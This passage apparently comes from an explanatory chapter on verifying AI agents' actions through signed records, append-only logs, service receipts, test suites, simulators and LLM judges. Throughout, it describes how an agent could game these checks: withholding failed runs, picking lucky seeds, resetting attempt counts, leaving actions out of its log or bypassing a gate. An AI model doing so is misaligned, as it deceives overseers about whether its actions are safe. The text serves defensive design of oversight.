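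| Succinct proof | Little, but producing the proof is costly | Many calculations in principle, though floating-point ones are difficult | The translation and the proof system's settings |
| Verifier tests each step | One simulation of every proposed step | Systems with an exact model and a safe fallback | The model and the fallback |

For the pump, having the gate rerun the full simulation is the best choice if the simulation is quick, because this needs no new mathematics and removes the simulator's signing key as a target. If the gate runs on a small controller that can't hold the simulator, checking the flows and pressures is a good substitute. The site would need challenges or succinct proofs only if it had to rely on a simulation too large to repeat in time.

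A gate that recomputes everything still needs signatures to show that the pipe data came from the site's engineers and that the relief line's position came from the control system.

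## Runs that are left out of the record

Recomputing a result confirms what one run produced, but not how many other runs there were. In the invented pump example, the agent can submit one lucky run and withhold the failures. If the gate repeats that run with the same seeds, it gets the same result. New seeds would probably expose the trick, but a gate that cannot rerun the simulation needs another way to detect the failures.

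A signature doesn't show whether other runs were left out, because it covers only the record it belongs to. The simulator may have signed 19 FAIL records as well as one PASS, but deleting the FAIL records has no effect on the signature of the PASS.

### What repeated attempts are worth

Consider a separate invented example. An agent must pass all 30 scenarios in a test suite before a site will deploy it. The scenarios are independent, and the agent has a 10% chance of failing each one. The probability that it passes one run of the suite is

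0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042,

or about 4.2%, so a single honest run will usually expose it. If the agent runs the suite 20 times with fresh randomness, the probability that at least one run passes is

1 − (1 − 0.9³⁰)²⁰ ≈ 0.58.

| Runs of the suite | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 58% |
| 70 | 95% |

The agent that finally passes still fails one scenario in ten.

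Retrying only the failed scenarios takes much less work. With one retry, the agent fails a scenario only if it fails twice, which has a probability of 1%. It then passes the suite with probability 0.99³⁰, or 74%, and needs about three extra scenario runs on average. A second retry raises the probability of passing to 97%.

### Counting every attempt

The checking service can create an entry for each run before it starts, listing the agent's version, the scenario set and the seeds, and add the result when the run ends. An entry with no result means the run was unfinished or its result was withheld. The site should count it as a failure, because otherwise the agent could crash any run that was going badly. If a power cut ended the run, the maintainers can cancel the entry, provided their evidence for the power cut doesn't come from the agent.

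Numbering runs consecutively makes missing entries easy to find. If the agent presents run 20, the gate can request the results of runs 1 to 19. The service must assign the numbers and keep a separate series for each agent. In a shared series, a gate that saw only one agent's runs could not tell whether a missing run was withheld or belonged to another agent. The gate can't detect runs missing from the end of a series from the numbers alone. If run 12 passed and run 13 failed, the agent can present only the first 12, so the gate has to get the latest run number from the service.

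Registration achieves little if the agent chooses the seeds and has its own copy of the simulator. It can try thousands of seeds in private, then register one it knows will pass. The checking service should therefore choose the seeds at random, after the agent has committed to an exact request. The agent might still ask for seeds, test them in private and abandon the run if they fail, so the service has to count the run from the moment it issues the seeds.

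The decision rule must then account for every attempt. If the site accepts only the first run, the agent in the example has a 4.2% chance of passing. If it allows three runs and accepts any pass, the chance is 12%. A site that has to allow many runs can pool their results. After 20 runs, the agent has attempted 600 scenarios and failed about 60, so its failure rate is clear even if one run was perfect.

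The site also has to define what counts as another attempt. If the count restarts for every new action digest, the pump agent can reset it by asking for 5.49 bar instead of 5.50. If it restarts for every new version of the agent, a developer can reset it by changing one comment in the code. The site could count all of a day's requests for pump P1 together and restart the count for a new version only after a person has reviewed the change.

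### Hash chains

These measures depend on a list of runs that nobody can shorten unnoticed. A hash chain exposes some deletions by linking each entry to the one before it. Suppose the checking service logs four entries: *e*₁ (run 1 starts), *e*₂ (run 1 returns FAIL), *e*₃ (run 2 starts) and *e*₄ (run 2 returns PASS). With H for hashing and ‖ for joining, as before, it computes

*c*₁ = H(*e*₁), *c*₂ = H(*c*₁ ‖ *e*₂), *c*₃ = H(*c*₂ ‖ *e*₃), *c*₄ = H(*c*₃ ‖ *e*₄).

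If someone deletes the FAIL entry, the remaining entries no longer produce *c*₄. A reader can detect the deletion this way only if they got *c*₄ from a reliable source, because whoever runs the log can delete the entry, recompute every later value and sign the new chain.

Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, chains together receipts that record whether a policy allowed an agent to use a tool. Each receipt contains the hash of the whole previous receipt, including its signature. Farley warns that removing receipts from the end leaves every remaining link and signature valid, and that the latest receipt is usually the one an operator would most like to hide. To detect such a removal, a verifier needs a signed statement of the number of receipts and the final hash. The statement must be kept where the issuer can't rewrite it, or the issuer can delete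 it along with the receipts. Without such a statement, a verifier may report that the receipts are intact, but not that the set is complete.

An agent can also hide a failed run by starting a new chain. In Farley's format, neither the first receipt in a chain nor a receipt outside any chain links to an earlier one. If an agent could start a new chain for each of 20 runs, it would have 20 intact chains and could show the gate any one of them. The gate therefore has to be set to accept only the expected chain.

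Like Krausz's format, this one is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not an adopted standard. The 29 August 2026 version expires on 2 March 2027 unless Farley renews it. His company, ScopeBlind, makes the reference implementation.

### Logs that can only grow

To check one entry in a hash chain, a reader must also work through the later entries. A transparency log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, like the one for the pump's four results, and publishes the root each time the log grows. *R*₄ denotes the root over the four entries above. An *inclusion proof* shows that the log contains a particular entry, such as the FAIL in *e*₂, by providing the few other digests a reader needs to recompute the root from that entry.

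Now suppose run 3 adds a start entry and a FAIL, with digests *L*₅ and *L*₆. The new root is

*C* = H(*L*₅ ‖ *L*₆), *R*₆ = H(*R*₄ ‖ *C*).

A *consistency proof* shows that the longer log begins with the same entries as the shorter one. Here it consists of *C* alone. A reader who kept *R*₄ computes H(*R*₄ ‖ *C*) and compares the result with *R*₆. If the operator had since deleted or changed the first FAIL, the first part of the tree would have a different digest, and the operator could not find a *C* that made the comparison succeed. For most other pairs of log sizes, the proof needs a few more digests.

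Both proofs cover only entries that are in the log, so neither reveals a run that the operator never logged. The operator can also keep two logs, showing the auditor one that contains the FAIL and the gate one that omits it. Each log has valid proofs, so the auditor and the gate can detect the difference only by comparing their roots.

Outside witnesses make that comparison for them. Each witness stores the last root it signed. When the operator publishes a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs only if the proof is valid. The gate and the auditor accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. Suppose there are four witnesses and a root needs three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so one dishonest witness is not enough for the operator to get two conflicting logs signed.

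The operator could still show the gate an old root, signed before the latest failure, so the gate should refuse roots above a certain age. Witnesses don't have to read the entries, which helps keep the contents confidential but also means they cannot tell whether the log is missing a run.

### The IETF's SCITT standard

The IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) working group has standardised an architecture for such logs. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2026) describes how an issuer signs a statement and submits it to a *transparency service*. The service verifies the signature, applies its published registration policy and adds the statement to its log. It then returns a signed receipt with an inclusion proof, which anyone with the service's public key can check offline.

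The log must be append-only, show everyone the same sequence of entries, and keep enough information for auditors to repeat the registration checks. Every service has to support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional, so a site that wants outside witnesses should confirm that its service supports both.

The standard deals with software supply chains, though its design can carry other signed statements. A pump site could register the start and result of every simulation, and its gate could refuse any result without a receipt. But the receipt would cover only the run the agent presented. To find other runs, the gate would have to retrieve every statement with the same subject, and the issuer fills in that field. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that transparency does not stop issuers from being dishonest but makes it possible to hold them accountable.

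The architecture became a Proposed Standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the IETF group's list of documents, showed a companion specification for the programming interface awaiting publication in late November. The IETF's steering group was still evaluating a receipt format for one type of log. The page also lists 39 related documents, many of them individual drafts about AI agents. One, *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Run Evaluation Criteria*, covers registering criteria before an evaluation. The number of drafts shows interest, but the IETF has not agreed on a format for agents' actions.

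### Receipts from the service that receives the action

Even a well-witnessed log is incomplete if the party writing the entries leaves some out. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) have both the agent and a governance service sign each receipt, but they assume that every receipt reaches an append-only ledger.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving the agent's request should write the record. The draft, dated 30 May 2026, specifies a protocol called Sello, which works as follows:

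1. The agent carries a signed authorisation token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The receiving service verifies the token and either performs or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, digests of the input and output, the outcome and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, then signs it.
4. The service submits the receipt to a public log with outside witnesses.
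5. The owner searches the log for the token's digest, checks the proofs and signatures, and decrypts the receipts.

The token's signature prevents the agent from replacing the owner's encryption key with another. The agent also has no key for signing receipts and can't remove receipts from the log.

A service's receipt can reveal an action that an agent left out of its own log. If the pump agent uses a leaked password after a refusal, the validator in *Proof of Execution* has no event to examine. The pump controller's receipt would record the command, provided that the controller rejects commands without a token. Farley's receipts would not be enough, because they record only the policy's decision, not what happened afterwards.

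The same method would expose omitted runs if the simulation service issued a receipt for every run, including failures. Only the owner can read the results, which is a problem if the owner is hiding them. But the token's digest and the service's key identifier are not encrypted, so a gate that has the token could at least count the service's receipts.

#### What can still be missing

Figuera distinguishes the security of each receipt from the completeness of the set. If 20 receipts match the owner's search and the log's operator returns only ten, those ten still pass every check. The omission may be accidental. Sigstore's public log Rekor, which Sello uses as its reference, doesn't index the field that contains the token's digest, so searching for it may need extra software. Figuera suggests three remedies. The log could sign a statement that its results include every match up to a given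 log size, the owner could download the whole log and search it, or services could submit each receipt to several independent logs. The current version of Sello includes none of these guarantees.

A service that colludes with the agent's operator can sign false receipts, and an action that involves no participating service produces no receipt. Without a receipt, the owner can't tell whether the agent was idle or acted elsewhere. Figuera proposes that some services send regular "heartbeat" receipts, so that a gap would be evidence that receipts were suppressed, but has not built this.

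To limit the damage from a stolen signing key, the owner judges receipts signed with a withdrawn key by when they entered the log, not by the time written in them.

The cryptography takes little time. In Figuera's own tests on a laptop, a service took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and the owner took 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. The log was simulated on the same machine, so these times exclude network delays. The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

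### Testing the claim that a log is complete

Companies that run agents often claim that their logs are "complete and tamper-proof". The chapter *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, October 2026) sets out the evidence needed to check this. To check that the supplied entries are unaltered, an auditor verifies the signatures and the hash chain against a checkpoint held by another party. To check for missing entries, the auditor compares the log with a record the agent does not write, such as the log of a gateway that every relevant action must pass through.

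Even with this evidence, the auditor cannot confirm that a log is tamper-proof, because the checks can expose tampering but not prevent it. The auditor also cannot rule out events missing from both records.

Zhao illustrates the difference with an invented case about an agent that sends email. The agent's signed, hash-chained log verifies correctly but contains only three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao classifies the fourth email as "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it.

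Better cryptography would not reveal whether an agent left an action out of its log, as a short proof shows. Two possible histories can produce the same log: one in which every action complied with the policy, and another in which the agent also took a forbidden action and left it out. The log, its signatures and any checkpoint of its entries are identical in both, so an auditor who reads only these must reach the same verdict in both, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. An auditor can still refute a claim of compliance from an incomplete log, because one proven violation is enough.

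Zhao also cites a preprint by Dai and colleagues that tested this on 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the agent software's own log detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. Zhao has not tested the audit method itself, and the proofs assume that the independent record is accurate and out of the agent's reach.

Zhao requires a claim to state five things before anyone reads the evidence: its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. In the invented test suite, "the agent passed" would become "this version of the agent passed all 30 scenarios in its first registered run, and nobody ran the suite for it before then". The evidence would be the checking service's register and an independent record, the job accounts of the computers that run the tests. If the register shows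 one run and the accounts show 20, the claim has no support until somebody explains the other 19. A run on a developer's own computer would appear in neither record, but the developer couldn't use it to pick a lucky seed if the checking service chose the seeds afterwards.

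## What an authentic pass does not prove

Suppose the gate has a genuine, fresh and complete record. In the invented pump example, the relief line is open again, and an untampered simulation of the rise to 5.5 bar peaks at 7.6 bar and returns PASS. The signature is valid, the digests match, and the register shows no other runs. The executor then raises the pressure, which reaches 8.4 bar rather than the simulated 7.6 bar.

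The cause is a worn relief valve. The control system correctly reports that the valve is open, but the valve lets through only part of the flow it should, and the simulator does not model wear. Nobody has forged anything, so the gate's checks pass. Rerunning the simulation gives 7.6 bar, and a succinct proof would confirm that the simulator computed it correctly.

An authentic pass establishes that a particular simulator, given particular inputs, produced a result within a set limit. The site can conclude that the action is safe only if the scenarios also include the dangerous conditions and the simulator predicts how the real plant behaves. The judge (the program, model or person that turns an outcome into a verdict) must also interpret the outcome correctly, and the limit must rule out the harm the site wants to prevent.

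### How much thirty passes show

Suppose an agent passes all 30 scenarios in a suite, and nobody repeated the suite until it passed. If the scenarios are independent and the agent's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest failure rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

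The agent may therefore fail about 9.5% of the time, or roughly one case in eleven. Lowering this bound takes many more scenarios.

| Passes with no failures | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound on the failure rate holds only for situations drawn in the same way as the scenarios. If one in ten real cases is of a kind the suite never includes, the agent might fail all of those, and its overall failure rate could be almost 19%. Thirty small variations on one scenario are not independent, so they may provide little more evidence than a single run.

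The formula doesn't apply to the pump's four runs, because the maintainers chose them to cover the day rather than drawing them at random. Their value depends on how well the maintainers chose. If a factory that normally uses water all night closes for a holiday, demand may fall below the lowest level in the night scenario, and the pressure will then peak higher than in any of the four runs.

Tuan and Sanyal tested how much suites of 30 scenarios miss, as part of their work on the Trust Certificate. They compared four ways of having a language model write the scenarios, using each method three times for each of five combinations of industry and country, which produced 60 suites and 1,800 scenarios. They checked the suites against a list of 125 regulatory requirements, 25 for each combination. They also planted 25 faults in the agents' instructions, such as a required solvency margin of 80%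 instead of the correct 100%, and ran the scenarios to see which faults they exposed.

| What the model had when it wrote the scenarios | Requirements covered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| Five types of user and six types of scenario | 33% | 53% |
| Passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The full structured ontology (the proposed method) | 48% | 40% |

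The proposed method had the best coverage, but it reached only about half of the required 95%. A suite of 30 scenarios could in principle have covered all 25 requirements, so its size alone does not explain the shortfall. The method's lead was statistically significant only over the method based on types of user.

The proposed method also detected the fewest faults, but this does not show that it is worse at finding them. The study reports no significant differences in fault detection, and the method's rate rose to 51% and 56% when two other models wrote the scenarios. More importantly, even the best of the four methods missed 43% of the faults, all of which the researchers had planted. An agent with a known fault could therefore pass without any forgery and receive a genuine certificate.

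Established benchmarks have gaps too. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined three agent safety benchmarks across 12 simulated environments. They turned each benchmark's test cases into a short list of safety rules and gave the rules to an agent. Then they generated new cases and counted how often the agent still behaved unsafely. In one case, the user asked the agent to answer an email about an invoice and use the payment link in it. The agent answered the right email but took the link from a different, forwarded one.

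The researchers estimated that the benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe behaviour uncovered. The share ranged from 7% to 13% for GPT-5 in five environments, and from 28% to 46% for the weaker Qwen3-32B. These are not failure rates in ordinary use, because the generator was searching for unsafe behaviour. A language model labelled the results, and it was 91.5% accurate in an earlier evaluation, so labelling errors could account for a good part of the lowest figures.

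Some dangers may be missing from every suite a site could choose. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), no benchmark tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when software summarises a long conversation to save space.

### Simulators that are too kind

More scenarios would not have exposed the worn valve, because every run would have used the same model of it. Operators can find this kind of error only by comparing predictions with measurements. They could, for example, raise the pump to 4.5 bar first and compare the measured peak pressure with the simulated one. If the measured peak is well above the prediction, they have a reason to stop before 5.5 bar.

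For agents that deal with people, the simulator is often another language model playing the customer, as in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated customer in τ-bench follows an assigned goal and ends the conversation only once that goal is satisfied. The customer therefore cannot decide against the purchase.

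Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured the difference between simulated customers and real ones. They had 451 people attempt the same 165 tasks with the same agent and compared their behaviour with that of 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they quietly changed course where a real person would have objected. This made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people.

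The researchers combined six measures of similarity to real users into a score out of 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not always more realistic customers, so upgrading the model may not fix the simulator. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a more promising method, in which researchers trained user models on real conversations. Assistants performed substantially worse when tested with these models, which suggests that the usual simulators had masked their weaknesses.

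### Judges that misread the outcome

The pump's verdict comes from comparing two numbers, and even this simple check can give the wrong result. A program that reads hourly averages will miss a one-minute spike. An agent's work often produces no single number to compare, so developers commonly use a language model as the judge.

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it can see. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, compared several judges on 100 episodes in which an agent worked as a personal assistant. People had already decided whether the agent met each of 2,586 criteria. In one episode, the agent replied that it had updated a spending report. The report gave a total of $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent had retrieved came to $1,832.48. A judge that reads only the agent's reply cannot detect this discrepancy.

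The researchers scored the judges with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge misses failures or raises false alarms. A judge that read only the reply scored 0.65. Their own system, Sauron, used the same underlying model and scored 0.96 by checking each claim against the final state of the files and the log of the agent's actions, but it cost about four times as much to run. In a separate test with planted failures, Sauron detected 97% of them and raised false alarms on 2% of clean runs. Scale AI developed Sauron and took the episodes from its own collection, so these results need independent confirmation.

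A site can correct a pass rate for the judge's errors if it knows how large they are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes measuring them on a sample of cases that people have also labelled. Let *a* be the share of real successes that the judge accepts, *b* the share of real failures that it rejects, and *r* the pass rate it reports. The true pass rate is then

(*r* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

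Suppose a judge accepts 98% of successes but rejects only 70% of failures, and reports a pass rate of 81%. Because it wrongly accepts 30% of failures, the true rate is (0.81 − 0.30) / (0.98 − 0.30), or 75%. Under the Trust Certificate's thresholds, the agent should be Rejected, but the uncorrected figure makes it Conditional.

The correction is uncertain because it relies on a limited sample of labelled cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that reports include confidence intervals and explain how the judge was calibrated. The correction also applies only to the average. It does not identify which verdicts were wrong, so it cannot help a gate that has to act on a single verdict.

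In the Trust Certificate study, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged every result, and in the main experiment it had also written the scenarios. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that a model may favour its own work, and leave comparison with human judges to future research. One of them designed both the ontology and the list of requirements used to measure its coverage, so the coverage figures lack an independent check.

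### Rules that ask for the wrong thing

The pump site's limit of 8.0 bar may be wrong. Suppose the company has connected an older street to the network since the engineers set the limit, and the pipes there can take only 7.0 bar. An accurate simulation that peaks at 7.6 bar will then return PASS for a change that bursts those pipes. The digest of the limits file still matches, because the file is the one the site approved.

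Scores for agents can have the same fault. τ-bench passes an agent if the final state of the shop's database matches the expected one. Zhou and colleagues found that this score bore little relation to how human customers rated the service. The benchmark can also fail an agent that solved the customer's problem in a different but valid way.

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) proposes judging each claim about an agent separately, because no single score can support all of them. Alzahrani tried this in a simulated market, on an investment agent that contains no language model. One component detects the state of the market, and a generator uses this to produce possible future returns. A gate accepts or rejects those returns, and a solver then chooses a portfolio that obeys fixed limits. Alzahrani recorded a verdict on ten claims.

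| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Information that could improve decisions was available | Supported |
| The agent took advantage of it | Unsupported |
| The generator was losing value | Supported |
| Better detection of the market's state would not help | Unresolved |
| Repairing two of the generator's outputs together helps | Supported |
| The joint repair achieves more than the sum of the two | Unresolved |
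| The agent's actions stayed within the fixed limits | Supported, for the reported runs |
| A log shows how the solver reached each answer | Supported |
| The gate certifies the quality of decisions | Unsupported |
| The system can contain an attack on its trusted parts | Not evaluated |

The gate is supposed to check the predicted average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The claim about it failed because the gate compares that prediction with one actual loss at a time. Alzahrani explains that such a comparison cannot identify the average, however many losses it uses.

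When he then attacked the system by bypassing the gate altogether, the results hardly changed. The agent's risk-adjusted return fell from 0.56 to 0.55, and its largest loss from a peak was slightly smaller. Every action stayed within the limits, and the solver's log was complete. An operator watching these measures would not have noticed that the gate had been bypassed.

In another attack, a hostile controller raised the return score to 0.83, partly by accepting a larger loss from the peak (16.7% compared with 10.5%). Anyone who looked only at the return score would have mistaken the attack for an improvement. These trials used only five simulated runs for each attack, and Alzahrani did not attack the component that enforces the limits.

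### What no set of rules can check in advance

Even with a correct rule and an accurate model, a gate cannot always confirm that a program obeys the rule. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proved a theorem about this. In his setting, an AI agent submits programs and a gatekeeper decides, before they run, which ones to allow. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

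1. The agent may write any program that a general-purpose language can express, with no limit on running time or memory.
2. The rule concerns only what an observer can see the program do, such as its actions and answers.
3. A machine must be able to check the evidence for every verdict in a finite time.

Under these assumptions, the gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation of the rule "never perform the forbidden action" by running the program until the violation happens. But no set of checking rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. For two other rules, "never let the output depend on a secret" and "always answer eventually", no set of checking rules can identify exactly the programs that comply, or exactly those that don't.

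The proof uses a program that first runs a calculation and performs the forbidden action only if the calculation finishes. The program is safe exactly when the calculation runs forever. A gatekeeper that could approve all such safe programs could therefore identify every calculation that never finishes. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules this out. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Mathematicians have not settled whether such a number exists, so nobody can currently certify that program.

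A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit. The gatekeeper cannot always answer sooner. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that obtains the gatekeeper's verdict on the program itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. Any gatekeeper that answers well before the limit will be wrong about this program.

A gate still has several useful options under the theorem. It can accept only programs from a restricted class that it can check, though it will then refuse some safe ones. It can set a time limit, or run the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action when the program attempts it. A site can also rewrite the rule to require a visible event, as in "publish a signed attestation before acting". The gate can then confirm that the program published an attestation, although the attestation may still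 be false.

The proof concerns the worst case. Among 2.2 million short random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one whose status Pérez-Acle could establish. The difficult programs are those that someone designs to defeat the gate, which matters if the agent may be hostile. The pump request is much simpler, since it specifies one pump and one pressure. The theorem would matter if the agent submitted its own control program to run the pump indefinitely.

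### Does signing make weak tests look strong?

One objection to signed results is that they make poor tests look more trustworthy than they are. A signature is equally valid on a certificate based on 48% of the requirements and on one based on 95%. A manager who sees "Approved" and "signature valid" may take both as evidence of safety, and stop asking what the test covered. The site may also spend money on keys and secure hardware that it should have spent on a better simulator.

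Alzahrani's experiment partly supports this objection. The system's records stayed in perfect order after he removed the check meant to protect the quality of its decisions. But neither he nor Tuan and Sanyal studied how people respond to such records, so their work does not show how much a signature changes a reviewer's judgement.

Even a good test is useless if someone can change its result. Three thousand passes bound the failure rate at 0.1% only if the agent really achieved them. Signed records also make it easier to find and correct weak tests. If the worn valve causes an accident, the site can use the simulator's digest to find every other pass that relied on the same faulty model and withdraw those still in force.

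The reply makes a convincing case for signing, but it does not justify vague claims. False authority comes mainly from signing the word "safe" when the evidence supports something much narrower. Alzahrani's format avoids this by attaching to each claim its evidence and the conditions under which it holds. For the pump, the signed claim could be that this version of the simulator predicts a peak of 7.6 bar in four demand scenarios, assuming the relief valve works as new. If the claim also included the line "valve wear: not evaluated", the operator would know to have the valve inspected before raising the pressure.
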